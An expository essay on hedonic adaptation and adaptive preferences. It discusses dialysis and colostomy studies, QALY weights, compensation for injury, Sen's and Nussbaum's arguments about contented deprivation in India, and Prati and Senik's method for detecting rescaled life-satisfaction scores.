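The controls expected life on dialysis to be unpleasant on balance, about a point below their own typical week. The two groups' sampled moods actually differed by 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant. Given the spread of the answers, the true difference could plausibly be as large as about 0.3, still less than a third of what the controls expected. The patients showed no sign of exaggerating, since their memories of the week matched their sampled moods exactly. The controls remembered their week as worse than it had been.

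A weakness of the study is that only 35% of eligible patients agreed to take part. Riis and colleagues gave a short questionnaire to many of those who had refused, and their average mood was similar to the participants' (0.74). But some patients said they were too tired from treatment to complete it, so the results may still leave out the most exhausted patients.

The patients' guess about life without kidney disease is harder to interpret. They thought their mood would have averaged 1.16, far above the 0.83 that healthy people recorded. Riis and colleagues conclude that patients do not realise how far they have adapted. They suggest that patients imagine the joy of being cured, which would fade, and mistake it for the ordinary mood of a healthy person.

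Patients would also have produced these numbers if they graded their moods more leniently than controls did. A patient who called a middling afternoon "slightly pleasant" would give a truly pleasant life a very high mark. Riis and colleagues could not rule this out, but they doubt it, because patients and outsiders still disagreed in the team's other studies when the scales had more clearly defined points.

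### Trading years of life for a cure

If dialysis patients feel about as well as anyone else, we might expect them to give up little for a cure. Researchers measure this with the *time trade-off*. They ask people to imagine having a certain time left to live in their present condition, then ask how much of it they would give up to spend the rest in good health.

Loewenstein and Ubel report a study of people with a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel through an opening in the abdomen so that waste collects in a bag. Researchers asked them to imagine having 120 months to live. The median patient would have given up 18 of those months to have a normal bowel. That patient values 120 months with a colostomy as much as 102 months without one, so each month with a colostomy is worth 102 ÷ 120 = 0.85 of a healthy month. Health economists use such figures as weights in calculating quality-adjusted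 life years (QALYs). Ten years with a colostomy then count as 8.5 QALYs, and a cure lasting ten years is worth 1.5.

Loewenstein and Ubel cite a 1976 study by the economist George Torrance in which many dialysis patients were willing to give up over half their remaining years for normal kidneys. Such answers do not seem careless. *Quality of Life in End-Stage Renal Disease* reports that 42 of 50 patients could complete a version of the time trade-off, which asks how many years of life people would give up for better health, and that answers given six weeks apart correlated at 0.80. However, Riis and colleagues sampled the moods of different patients nearly thirty years after Torrance's study, so it is uncertain whether the same dialysis patients would report an ordinary mood and still give up half their remaining years.

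The evidence on colostomies comes from a single survey, reported in *Misremembering colostomies?* (Smith, Sherriff and colleagues, 2006). The researchers wrote to 195 people who had had a colostomy, 100 of whom had since had it reversed, and surveyed 567 members of the public over the internet. Current patients, former patients and the public all rated their current quality of life and completed the time trade-off for life with a colostomy.

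Kahneman reports that the groups differed little or not at all in how they currently felt. But former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than current patients did, and about as much as the public did. He reports that the loss of value was twice as large among former patients as among current ones. If that ratio holds for the median answer, former patients would give up roughly 36 of the 120 months, so a month with a colostomy would be worth about 0.7 of a healthy one.

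Former patients have lived with a colostomy, so ignorance cannot be the whole explanation for their answers. Smith and colleagues suggest that they misremembered the experience and relied on a theory of what a colostomy must have done to their lives. Kahneman's work on memory offers another possible explanation. He describes two men who rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, one for 8 minutes and the other for 22. The second man had more pain in total, but the first judged his examination to be worse because it ended while the pain was severe. In such studies, the average of the worst moment and the last one predicts people's later judgement well, and the length of the episode hardly matters. If former colostomy patients remember in the same way, a few humiliating accidents could outweigh a year of ordinary days.

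Other explanations do not involve bad memory. The former patients are different people from the current ones, and a person who expects surgeons to reverse a colostomy has less reason to get used to it. Kahneman stresses that people also judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to their current state, and that losses weigh more heavily. A healthy person would be losing a normal bowel while a current patient would be gaining one, so on this account their answers would differ even if both knew exactly what a colostomy is like.

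### Experienced utility and decision utility

Kahneman's names for the two kinds of measurement are now standard. *Experienced utility* is how good or bad life feels as a person lives it. The idea goes back to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, and in 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth gave it a mathematical form: happiness over a period is the area under the curve of momentary feeling. In symbols,

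U = ∫ u(t) dt

where u(t) is how good the person feels at time t. Five minutes of pain at level 2 are then as bad as ten minutes at level 1, provided that level 2 really is twice as bad. *Decision utility* is the value that an outcome has for a person when they choose, and researchers infer it from choices. The beeping computers measured experienced utility, and the time trade-off measures decision utility.

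Patients who report good moods might still give up years of life for a cure because they overestimate how much happier it would make them, so their willingness does not prove that they are secretly miserable. A rough calculation from the dialysis figures shows how much this error could matter. Suppose a patient cares only about mood, and regards a life of neutral mood as no better than death. Ten years at the patients' mood of 0.70 add up to 84 mood-months (120 × 0.70). At the healthy controls' mood of 0.83, a person reaches that total in 101 months, so the patient should give up about 19 months for a cure. If the patient wrongly expects a healthy mood to be 1.16, 72 months seem to be enough, and the patient would give up about 48.

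This calculation also makes patients' ordinary happiness easier to reconcile with their willingness to make a large sacrifice for a cure. Riis and colleagues could not distinguish a mood gap of 0.13 from zero, yet a gap of that size would justify giving up about 19 months out of ten years. The result depends heavily on the assumption about death. If being dead is as bad as the lowest mood on the scale, the 19 months shrink to between 5 and 6.

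Loewenstein and Ubel think that mistaken forecasts explain only part of the gap. After doing the exercise about their own past adaptation, people predicted happier lives with a disability, but the exercise made no significant difference to what they would give up to avoid one. The researchers tested this for paraplegia, colostomy, amputation and chronic pain, using the time trade-off and the *standard gamble*, which asks what risk of death a person would accept for a cure. The results suggest that people want to be healthy for reasons besides mood, though the exercise may have been too weak to change answers about life and death.

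Loewenstein and Ubel list several things people value besides how they feel from moment to moment, including having a wide range of things they could do, even if they never do them, and a life story that makes sense. In one study they cite, people read about patients who spent their last 30 days in intensive care. The median respondent would have shortened the patient's life by 8.3 months in exchange for a final month with less pain, more control, more say over treatment and better support for the family. Feeling better for one month could not make up for losing eight, so these respondents were not adding up moments of pleasure.

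But people's choices are poor evidence of what is good for them when those choices contradict each other. Loewenstein and Ubel describe a choice between two operations for colon cancer, each curing 80% of patients without complications. With the first, the remaining 20% die. With the second, 16% die and 4% survive with a complication such as a colostomy or chronic diarrhoea. More than 90% of people said they preferred each complication to death, yet a majority chose the operation with more deaths. Witteman, Ubel and colleagues examined the same kind of inconsistency in *Colostomy Is Better Than Death* (2010). If people will accept a higher risk of death to avoid a small chance of something they consider better than death, it is hard to treat 18 months in a time trade-off as an exact measure of welfare.

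Loewenstein and Ubel also overstate how completely people adapt to paralysis. They write that people return to near-normal happiness "not long after" becoming paraplegic, but the 1978 study they cite found accident victims much less happy than controls. Panel studies also find lasting losses of life satisfaction after severe disability. For paralysis, then, experienced and decision utility both show a loss and differ mainly in its size. The strongest evidence that they diverge concerns dialysis and colostomies.

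### Whose values set health priorities

Health services that use QALYs have to decide whose trade-offs to use. According to Kahneman, Britain and most other places use the public's. Loewenstein and Ubel explain that the values come from members of the public who say how much money or time they would give up to be rid of a condition. In Sweden, the best-known exception, the agency that decides which medicines the state subsidises has long preferred values from people who have the condition.

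The choice can favour patients in some ways and disfavour them in others. The next table uses the rough colostomy weights from above, 0.85 for current patients and 0.7 for former patients, whose answers resembled the public's.

| Whose weight | Curing a colostomy for ten years | Keeping someone with a colostomy alive for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Current patients (0.85) | 1.5 QALYs | 8.5 QALYs |
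| The public, roughly (0.7) | 3 QALYs | 7 QALYs |

Compared with patients' values, the public's values double the benefit of a cure and reduce the benefit of keeping a patient alive. Using patients' values therefore makes a group that has adapted well a lower priority for a cure. If a health service used whichever weight was more generous in each case, the totals would make no sense. Ten extra years with a colostomy would count as 8.5 QALYs and curing it for those years as 3 more, for a total of 11.5, although ten years of perfect health count as only 10.

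Supporters of the public's values can argue that taxpayers fund the service, that any of them might one day need any of the treatments, and that patients may have lowered their aspirations. Supporters of patients' values can reply that the public is largely guessing, and that it overestimates the harm of some conditions and underestimates that of others. If outsiders overrate the harm of visible disabilities and underrate pain, a service that uses their values will spend too little on pain. Riis and colleagues make a similar point about paraplegia and depression, whose relative priority might change if policymakers considered patients' moods.

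Loewenstein and Ubel propose combining the two. They would assemble a random sample of the public, tell them what life with each condition is like, preferably using samples of patients' moods, and let them discuss priorities at length. This would correct the public's ignorance without judging health by mood alone. But Loewenstein and Ubel admit that nobody has found a way to make a person without a colostomy appreciate what life with one is like. If the exercise about adaptation is a fair guide, participants might come to believe that patients are happy and still value cures as much as before.

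### Compensation for lost happiness

Courts face a similar problem when they compensate accident victims for suffering as well as for lost earnings. Oswald and Powdthavee complain that courts have no rigorous way of doing this. Oswald and Powdthavee propose a model in which the judge tries to restore the victim's original level of well-being. The right payment, c, satisfies

v(z + c) − D = v(y)

where y is the victim's income before the accident, z is other support such as state benefits, v is the well-being that money provides, and D is the unhappiness that the disability causes. As the victim adapts, D falls and so does c. The payment rises with previous income, and each extra pound of benefits reduces it by a pound.

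Suppose the man in the wheelchair earned £40,000 a year and now has £15,000 in benefits, and let v be the natural logarithm. If D is 0.5 at first, the payment that restores his well-being is about £51,000 a year. Of this, £25,000 replaces income and about £26,000 makes up for unhappiness. If he then adapts by half, as Oswald and Powdthavee estimate for moderate disability, D falls to 0.25 and the payment drops to about £36,000 a year, of which £11,000 is for unhappiness. If he adapted completely, the payment would only replace his lost income. A judge could still award a single sum that allows for the expected decline in payments.

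The conclusion that adaptation should reduce compensation follows from the model's assumed aim, which there are good reasons to reject. Under the model, a victim who copes well would receive less than one who copes badly, and victims would have an incentive to seem miserable until the case ended. A high earner would also receive more than a low earner for the same unhappiness, because extra money does less for people who already have plenty.

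The time trade-offs suggest a deeper objection, that someone may have lost something they value even if their mood has recovered. A colostomy patient who feels fine but would give up 18 months of life to be rid of it has a grievance that a happiness score does not measure. English law recognises such losses by compensating *loss of amenity*, meaning lost ability to do things, separately from pain and suffering. In 1963 the House of Lords upheld such an award to a woman whose brain injury had left her with little awareness of her condition.

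However, judges and juries who put a price on the lost ability are still outsiders, and may picture the injury as the emergency staff did. Evidence about adaptation could help them with the part of the award meant to cover unhappiness, but it is little help in judging what the ability to walk is worth.

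## High satisfaction among deprived people

Outsiders tend to rate disabled people's lives as worse than disabled people themselves do. The economist Amartya Sen worried about the opposite mistake in cases of lasting poverty. People who have never had much may come to expect little and say they are content, and a government that relies on what they say may conclude that they need no help.

### Sen's argument

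Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, imagines a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has taught to be satisfied with his lot. Sen does not suggest that the man is lying, and he thinks the man's happiness is worth something, but he denies that satisfaction alone means the man is doing well. He also points out that people can learn to be happy without something they still value.

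Sen thinks people's desires are no better a guide to their welfare than their satisfaction is. Poor people tend to adjust their desires to what they can get, so a battered slave or a "tamed housewife" may dare to want so little that all her desires are met. Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, grants that this can be sensible, because someone who sees no prospect of change avoids disappointment by taking "pleasure in small mercies".

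The aspiration model, S = 7.5 + (C − A), shows how large the distortion could be. A woman whose circumstances have always been at 3 and who expects no better scores 7.5, the same as a woman whose circumstances are at 8 and who expects 8. For this reason, Sen would judge how well people live by what they can do and be, including whether they can eat properly, read, avoid an early death and appear in public without shame. He calls the conditions people achieve *functionings* and their ability to achieve them *capabilities*.

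### Who reports being ill in India

Sen's best-known evidence comes from comparing people's reports of their own illnesses with their actual health. In *Health*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, Sen (2002) contrasted a patient's "internal" view of their health with a doctor's "external" one. Kerala had the highest literacy in India and a life expectancy of about 74, yet its people reported far more illness than those in any other Indian state, even when he compared people of the same age. People in Bihar, where schools and clinics were very poor and lives were short, reported the least. Americans reported more of the same illnesses than Keralans did, so Bihar would be the healthiest of the three places if judged by these reports alone.

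Sen's explanation is that people with schooling and access to doctors learn to recognise treatable illnesses, while people without them see the same symptoms as a natural part of life. His comparison is rough, since the Indian illness figures date from the mid-1970s and the American ones from the mid-1980s, but the differences he described were very large.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, describes another of his examples. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, a survey near Calcutta asked widows and widowers about their health. Of the widowers, 45.6% called it "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5% of the widows did, and none chose "indifferent", although Indian widows tend to be especially short of food and medical care. Nussbaum does not mention a medical examination of these widows, so the example only works if they were as badly off as widows generally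 were.

*Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?* (Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2009) tested whether Sen's idea holds for individuals. If disadvantaged people fail to notice illness, Indians with no education should report less of it than the best educated. Three national surveys from between 1995 and 2004 showed the opposite on all four of the study's measures. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) gives some of that study's figures. People with no education had about 1.5 times the odds of reporting any illness, and about 2.5 times the odds of reporting being sick in the past 15 days. The 2017 paper repeated the test on a 2014 survey and also found that people of lower social and economic status reported more illness.

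So Sen was wrong if he meant that the poorest people in a population report the least illness. But poor people could report more illness than others and still fail to report much of what they have. If, in a district, 40% of uneducated people are ill and half of those notice, while 10% of educated people are ill and all of those notice, then 20% of the uneducated and 10% of the educated report an illness. The uneducated report more illness, as Subramanian and colleagues found, yet half of their illness is missing from the data.

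The differences between states that puzzled Sen also persist. In national surveys from the 1950s to 2014, Srinivasan and colleagues found that Kerala consistently reported much more illness than the national average and Bihar much less. A shortage of doctors might make everybody in Bihar, educated or not, less likely to recognise an illness, which would lower the state's total but leave the difference between its educated and uneducated people intact. Dilip (2002), which Srinivasan and colleagues summarise, found Sen's pattern among individuals too. Within Kerala, people in the households that spent the most per head were 41% more likely to report an illness than people in those that spent the least.

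The surveys may miss some long-standing conditions because of how they define illness. According to Srinivasan and colleagues, interviewers in the 1950s counted people as ill if, for example, they were confined to bed or could not carry on their normal activities. Later surveys counted any departure the person felt from physical or mental well-being. A woman who has been tired and breathless since she was fifteen may not feel any such departure, and so may not be counted as ill.

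The most direct test of self-reports is to examine the people who gave them. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared Indians' reports of high blood pressure and lung disease with diagnostic tests of the same people. The reports substantially understated both. This supports Sen's distrust of self-reports, but gives weaker support to his account of contentment. High blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so a man who has never had his measured fails to report it because he doesn't know he has it, not because he has lowered his standards.

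### How satisfied poor people are

None of these surveys asked people how satisfied they were with their lives. When researchers do ask, poor people usually report less satisfaction than richer people, so the scores reflect at least some of their deprivation.

In 2001 Robert Biswas-Diener and Ed Diener published interviews with 83 people in Calcutta who lived in slum housing, worked in brothels or slept on the street. Their average overall life satisfaction was slightly below neutral, though on average they were satisfied with particular parts of their lives. Biswas-Diener and Diener concluded that the interviewees were less satisfied than better-off groups but more satisfied than one might expect, partly because of their close relationships. However, nobody had measured how satisfied people expected them to be. The same was true of the accident victims in the 1978 study, who were also less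 unhappy than expected.

In a 2016 study, Andrew Clark, Conchita D'Ambrosio and Simone Ghislandi followed almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012 and found that people there do not get used to poverty. Life satisfaction fell when people became poor, fell further the poorer they were, and showed little sign of recovering while they stayed poor. Unemployment in Germany has a similarly lasting effect on life satisfaction.

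This evidence is strong, but it does not cover the people Sen had in mind. A panel study can measure adaptation to poverty only if it has a satisfaction score from before the person became poor, and no such score exists for someone born poor. Germans who fall into poverty also remember having more and live among people who still have more, which gives them reason to keep aspiring to more. A landless labourer whose parents and neighbours were all landless labourers has no such memory or comparison to keep aspirations high.

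Sebastian Galiani, Paul Gertler and Raimundo Undurraga (2018) studied the reverse case, in which very poor people's lives improve. A charity, TECHO, built basic houses in slums in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay for families chosen at random from those eligible. Families with new houses became much more satisfied with their quality of life than families without, but the gain faded within about 28 months. Their satisfaction with the house itself lasted. The German movers in the panel studies showed the same pattern, but random selection makes it much harder to attribute the TECHO result to differences between the families.

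This doesn't show that the houses stopped doing the families any good. An argument that Sen made about income in his 1985 lectures explains why. He distinguishes how satisfied a person is from how she ranks the things she could have. The figures below are invented.

| How satisfied she would be | In year 1 | In year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| In the new house | 8 | 6 |
| In the shack | 6 | 4 |

She reports a satisfaction of 6 both in year 1, when she lives in the shack, and in year 3, when she lives in the house. Yet in either year she would be two points less satisfied in the shack than in the house. In Sen's own version, her satisfaction falls even though she still prefers what she now has. An official who looked only at her scores would conclude that the house had achieved nothing, but could learn otherwise by asking which home she would rather live in.

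Asking people to rank their options therefore avoids the problem of rising aspirations. But this works only if they rank them sensibly, and Sen thinks that lasting deprivation distorts rankings too.

A recent survey shows how hard it is to tell whether satisfied people have adapted to deprivation. For *Livelihoods, well-being, and decision-making among women*, Paliwal and Paliwal (2026) interviewed 580 married or formerly married women in hill villages in Uttarakhand, northern India. Of these, 484 (83%) were satisfied or very satisfied with their lives, nine were dissatisfied and none was very dissatisfied. Only five had a formal job. Three-quarters had a household income below 100,000 rupees a year (under 275 rupees a day), and many combined housework with farming.

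Paliwal and Paliwal favour the explanation that the women's expectations have adjusted to a life with few alternatives, but they concede that their data fit other explanations equally well. Satisfaction may depend mostly on relationships, a sense of accomplishment and belonging to a community, which these women may have in plenty. Or the women may judge their lives against their own idea of what is usual. The health question practically required this, because the women had to say whether their health was better than usual, the same or worse. About 97% said the same or better, which does not show whether their usual health was good.

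Other details make the result less striking. Paliwal and Paliwal chose the villages and the women deliberately rather than at random, and they interviewed no men or better-off women for comparison. In addition, 57% of the women said they took part in both household and economic decisions, so most were not powerless at home.

### The fox and the grapes

Philosophers call a preference *adaptive* if limited options have shaped it in a way that makes it a poor guide to the person's good. The political theorist Jon Elster based his model of such preferences on the fable of the fox who wants some grapes, cannot reach them, and decides they are sour.

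In Nussbaum's summary of Elster's account, the fox changes his mind without control or awareness, unlike someone who deliberately tries to change their own character. His new preference would probably reverse if somebody lowered the branch, whereas a change of mind that comes from learning more is usually irreversible. Elster also offers a test, which is that necessity cannot have shaped a person's desire to do something if the person is free both to do it and not to do it.

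Nussbaum objects that this account is too broad. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and other children want to be basketball stars or to fly like birds. Most give up these hopes when they see they cannot fulfil them, much as the fox does, and are better off for it. She thinks resignation under feudalism was bad because people had stopped wanting political equality and a decent living, which people have a right to. So whether a preference is adaptive in the troubling sense depends on a theory of which goods matter most. Her own theory is a list of central capabilities, including bodily health, education and protection from violence.

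Nussbaum's account of adaptive preferences also covers people who never wanted what they lack. In a dry part of the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, she met women who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water in their village. Before a government awareness programme, they apparently did not think of themselves as malnourished or of their conditions as unhealthy, because they had known no others. Afterwards they protested to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They also washed more and kept flies off their food.

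The women became much more discontented, so the programme might well have looked like a failure if anyone had collected life-satisfaction scores. A finance ministry that counted WELLBYs would have recorded their new discontent as a loss, whereas Nussbaum counts it as progress.

### Getting used to it, or ceasing to want it

Hedonic adaptation concerns how people feel, while adaptive preference concerns what they want, and either can occur without the other. The dialysis patients in the beeper study and colostomy patients had largely got used to their conditions but still wanted to be rid of them. The dialysis patients felt about as good as healthy people but expected to be happier without kidney disease, and the colostomy patients would give up months of life for a cure.

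Vasanti, an Indian woman whom Nussbaum interviewed, stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She never got used to the beatings, and always thought they were painful and bad. But she also thought that wives had to put up with such things, and did not see herself as having a right not to be hit. Later she left him and began helping other battered women report their husbands to the police.

In the invented table, hedonic adaptation lowers the numbers for both the house and the shack, but the house still ranks higher. An adaptive preference changes their order or stops the person from considering the house at all.

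The women in Andhra Pradesh are hard to classify under this distinction. Nussbaum reports that they were happy with the improvements and would not have chosen to go back. Perhaps they would always have ranked clean water above dirty water if offered it, and had merely got used to doing without. Or the programme may have taught them to want something new. Nobody recorded their rankings beforehand, and offering a person clean water to find out can change what she wants. Their present view does not settle the question either, since people can misremember a condition they have left, as the former colostomy patients seem to have done.

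### Resignation and good sense

An adaptive preference can be equally hard to distinguish from a reasonable change of goals. Jayamma, another of the women Nussbaum interviewed, worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. She did all the housework and supported the children, while her husband spent his earnings on himself. Nussbaum reports that she did not complain or waste energy being upset about things she could not change.

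Accepting her wages was probably a wise way for Jayamma to cope, since she had little chance of changing them on her own and anger would only have made her days harder. She resembles the man in the wheelchair who stops wanting to run and takes up chess, except that he could not make his legs work, whereas the kiln's owner could have paid women more. Even if her attitude made sense for her, it is no reason for a government to think the wages fair.

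Jayamma's acceptance may also have helped to keep things as they were. Sen's 1987 paper treats a family as people who cooperate to produce a living and bargain, often tacitly, over who gets what. Sen predicts that if a woman attaches less value to her own well-being, the family will settle on an arrangement that is worse for her. She is likely to eat less, work more or see a doctor less often. In this model, a low aspiration is both a cause and a result of deprivation, so her satisfaction score could stay high because she asks for little, even as her conditions keep getting worse.

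Sen also warns against concluding that such women have no usable notion of their own welfare. Some researchers had reported that a typical Indian village woman would find a question about her personal welfare unintelligible, or would answer it for her family. Sen replies that such perceptions vary and can change quickly through politics or paid work outside the home, and that being undernourished is bad for a person whether or not she is inclined to talk about it. The observation still matters for surveys, because if a woman answers for her family, her rating may not reflect her own welfare.

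### Barnes's objection

Elizabeth Barnes, who defends the view that disability is a mere difference, argues in *The Minority Body* that it is circular to explain the disability paradox in the same way. On that explanation, the man in the wheelchair reports a 7 because he has decided, like the fox, that what he cannot reach is not worth having. But his contentment is adaptive in the troubling sense only if he has settled for something worse. To say that he has, one must already believe that his disability is bad for him, and his testimony is supposed to be evidence about whether it is.

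A critic would struggle to avoid the circle by saying that his preference is suspect because he formed it under pressure from something he could not change. Most non-disabled people are also content with bodies they did not choose and cannot exchange, and nobody discounts what they say. As Nussbaum's example of flying shows, adjusting to one's body is usually healthy.

Nussbaum argues for her list separately from any claim about what disabled people prefer, but it still does not show that a wheelchair user in a town with ramps and usable buses has settled for less by giving up walking. The list includes being able to move freely from place to place, which he can do. To show that he has settled for less, it would have to include walking itself, and Barnes could fairly ask why it should.

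The objection means that anyone who wants to discount a disabled person's contentment needs a reason other than their own conviction that the disability must be awful. Outsiders' convictions about this are often wrong, as the emergency staff's guesses about spinal injuries showed. But Barnes's argument does not show that disabled people do as well as others, since believing their reports includes believing those who say they are less satisfied than they used to be.

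The same argument gives much less protection to the reports of people in poverty, because the case against poverty does not rest on outsiders' dread of it. Hungry children stop growing, and people in places like Bihar die younger. Poor people also tend to say they are poor when asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the disability rights movement has spent far more effort than other movements on denying that its members are badly off. Advocates for other disadvantaged groups often complain that people overestimate how well their members are doing. Someone who says that a malnourished woman's contentment is a poor guide to how well off she is can therefore point to her weight, her illnesses and her chance of reaching 60, but has no similar evidence to cite about a healthy, well-housed man who cannot walk.

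But this evidence is about particular deprivations and does not justify discounting everything a poor person says. The people in Calcutta who reported satisfaction with parts of their lives gave no sign of having talked themselves into it. If a contented woman is hungry, there is reason to doubt that she is well fed but not that she is close to her sister.

Paliwal and Paliwal's argument is weaker here than Nussbaum's. They treat the scarcity of formal jobs among the women in Uttarakhand as a sign that the women's satisfaction may be adaptive. A woman who farms her family's terraces, lives among people she has known all her life and doesn't want to work in an office might reasonably object that they have assumed her life is worse when they needed to prove it. Their argument is stronger about unpaid drudgery and poor access to doctors, since she would probably accept a road and a clinic if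 offered them.

The same test can give different results for different parts of one person's contentment. If the man in the wheelchair no longer minds that he can't run, calling his attitude adaptive assumes that running is essential to a good life. There is more reason to be suspicious of his contentment if he no longer minds being out of work after a series of employers whose offices had stairs turned him down. Unemployment is one of the few misfortunes that people seldom get used to, and an employer could have installed a lift.

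## Changes in how people use the scale, and effects of the survey itself

If accident victims' average satisfaction rating rises from 5 in the first weeks to 6.25 two years later, they may have become more satisfied, or they may have begun to give higher numbers for the same level of satisfaction. To tell which, researchers need the victims to rate other things too, such as their old lives or other people's illnesses. They also need to know how much the wording of the question, the questions before it and the victims' mood affect the answers.

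### The algebra of a changing scale

Prati and Senik put the two possibilities into formulas that look almost alike. Let C stand for a person's circumstances and A for their aspirations, as in the aspiration model. If the person has adapted, then

LS = f(h(C, A))

where LS is the life-satisfaction score, h is latent satisfaction and f is the reporting function. Aspirations help to produce the feeling, so someone who comes to expect less feels better. If the person has rescaled, then

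LS = f(h(C), A)

Here circumstances alone produce the feeling, and aspirations affect only the number the person picks to describe it.

To measure rescaling, Prati and Senik need a definite reporting function. They assume that people put the worst life they can imagine at 0 and the best at 10, and space the numbers evenly in between. That gives

LS = h/d − k/d

where k is the latent satisfaction of somebody living the worst possible life and d is the width of one step on the scale. Both use the scale as it stood at the first survey, when k is 0 and d is 1. If people come to imagine better lives than before, while their idea of the worst life stays put, the scale stretches. With d at 1.1, someone whose latent satisfaction is 8 reports 7.3. If the worst and the best life both improve by two points, the scale shifts, k becomes 2, and the same person reports 6.

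An injury could shift the scale the other way. Suppose a woman's latent satisfaction falls from 8 to 5 after an accident and stays there. At first she uses the scale as she always has and reports 5. Over the next two years, she stops counting the lives now closed to her when she imagines the best possible one, so the top of her scale falls to what she would once have called an 8. Now d is 0.8, and she reports 5 ÷ 0.8 = 6.25. (Real answers are whole numbers, so these figures are better read as averages for a large group.) By the usual measure of adaptation, she has recovered (6.25 − 5) ÷ (8 − 5), or 42%, of what she lost, although her latent satisfaction has not changed since the accident.

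A shift would produce the same score. If she learned in the hospital that lives can be much worse than she had known, k might fall to −1.25, and her score would be 5 + 1.25 = 6.25.

The 42% is close to real estimates. Oswald and Powdthavee put the recovery of disabled Britons at between a third and a half, so a scale that shrank by about a fifth after the injury could account for all of the recovery they measured.

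### What people remember

Remembered satisfaction can help detect this, because people rate their past on the scale they use today. Suppose the woman is asked, two years after the accident, how satisfied she was before it. If she remembers the feeling correctly, her shrunken scale turns a latent 8 into 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10. The panel recorded her answer at the time as 8, so dividing the old score by the remembered one gives the stretch, 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8. Her current rating minus her remembered one is 6.25 − 10 = −3.75, and multiplying this by 0.8 gives −3, her true loss.

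However, one remembered score isn't enough to determine both d and k, so Prati and Senik do every calculation twice, once assuming that the scale only stretches or shrinks and once assuming that it only shifts.

The method also requires people to remember how they felt, but Easterlin thinks they judge the past by their present aspirations. The table applies these explanations to the woman. In the last two rows she has really adapted, because her aspirations have fallen by 1.25 points.

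| What happened | Satisfaction she feels now | Score she gives now | Score she now gives her old life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her idea of the best possible life came down | 5 | 6.25 | 10 |
| Her whole scale moved down | 5 | 6.25 | 9.25 |
| Her aspirations fell, and she remembers how she used to feel | 6.25 | 6.25 | 8 |
| Her aspirations fell, and she judges her old life by the new ones | 6.25 | 6.25 | 9.25 |

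A researcher sees only the last two columns, where the second and fourth rows are identical, although in one she is as unhappy as ever and in the other she has regained 1.25 points. A high rating of the past therefore can't show which is true, whereas a remembered score of 8 would count against rescaling.

### The United States and Ukraine

Interviewers have asked the ladder question for longer in the United States than anywhere else, and they often also asked people where they had stood five years before. Prati and Senik assembled these answers for 1959 to 2008. In 1959 Americans placed themselves at 6.58 on average, but in 1964 they recalled having stood at 5.92 five years earlier. In each survey people rated their past lives below their present ones, by 0.74 points on average, but the ratings of their present lives hardly rose over the period.

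Under the rescaling interpretation, Americans were getting happier but rating their lives by a stricter standard. After a small correction for faulty memory, the first step gives a stretch of 6.58 ÷ (5.92 + 0.12), or about 1.09, so the 1964 average of 6.81 would have been about 7.4 on the 1959 scale. Prati and Senik chain nine such steps. By 2008 the stretch is 2.42 and average latent satisfaction is 17.2, on a scale whose top was 10 in 1959. If the scale shifted without stretching, satisfaction roughly doubled. Real income per head almost tripled over the same years.

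A figure of 17.2 would mean that the average American in 2008 was far more satisfied than anybody in 1959 could imagine being. Prati and Senik treat this figure as one extreme, in which people never adapt, and the flat line of reported scores as the other, in which people never rescale. They expect the truth to lie in between, and they note that both extremes fit the same series of scores.

In Ukraine, the correction lowers the trend in life satisfaction instead of raising it. Average reported satisfaction was the same in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018, but Ukrainians interviewed in 2023 remembered 2018 as much better than people had rated it at the time. Prati and Senik estimate that latent satisfaction fell by about two points and that the scale moved down with it, so the best life people could imagine in 2023 would have been only an 8 in 2018.

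I struggle to think of a case where rescaling is a more natural explanation, since few people would conclude from the flat scores that the war had left Ukrainians as content as before.

Even so, the two surveys reached different people. Together they include fewer than 2,000 interviews, and by 2023 millions of Ukrainians had left the country.

The pandemic gives a similar result. Germans reported slightly higher satisfaction in 2020 than in the years before, but when a German panel survey asked in 2022 about each previous year, people remembered 2020 as clearly worse. They may have inferred this from 2020's reputation as a bad year. French data are less open to that objection, because the French statistical office asked people during 2020 how satisfied they had been a year earlier. Prati and Senik estimate that the French scale, which usually stretched by about 1.9% a year, shrank by 3% in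 2020.

### How far memory can be trusted

All of this depends on the 0.12-point correction for faulty memory. To estimate it, Prati and Senik interviewed 1,647 Americans twice, two weeks apart, and asked them the second time where they had stood two weeks earlier. The remembered scores were 0.12 points lower than the originals. Two weeks is too short for people's idea of the best possible life to change much, so Prati and Senik treat the whole difference as a memory error.

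They then assume that the error is the same over one year as over five. To test this, they asked 557 people in Britain which income bracket they had been in one year and two years earlier, and compared the answers with what the same people had reported at the time. The average error was the same for both years. This gives the assumption some support, but income is easier to look up or work out than satisfaction, and the American series relies on memories that are five years old.

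The error also varies between countries. Prati and Senik cite a similar two-week test in which South Africans misremembered by more than 0.4 points, and they advise against using the 0.12 correction outside the West, though they use it for Ukraine. A larger error of the same kind would make the fall in Ukraine bigger, because people would be underrating a past they already remembered as good. Nostalgia for life before the war would have the opposite effect, and a correction that is the same in peace and war can't allow for it.

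People notice some change in their own standards. In Prati and Senik's survey of 1,627 Americans, 42% thought their idea of the best possible life was higher than five years earlier, 20% thought it was lower, and the rest saw no change. About 30% saw no change at either end of the scale. Older people were less likely to report a change.

### Do corrected scores fit people's lives better?

If the corrected scores are closer to what people feel, they should track life events better. Prati and Senik tested this with German panel data from the 1980s, when interviewers asked people how satisfied they were and how satisfied they had been a year earlier. Events such as marriage and job loss explained 1.1% of the yearly variation in ordinary scores, and 1.5% or 2.2% in corrected scores, depending on the version of the correction. The improvement was larger in a British online panel. In the ordinary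 German scores, the birth of a child seems to lower satisfaction, but it raises satisfaction in one corrected version and makes no clear difference in the other.

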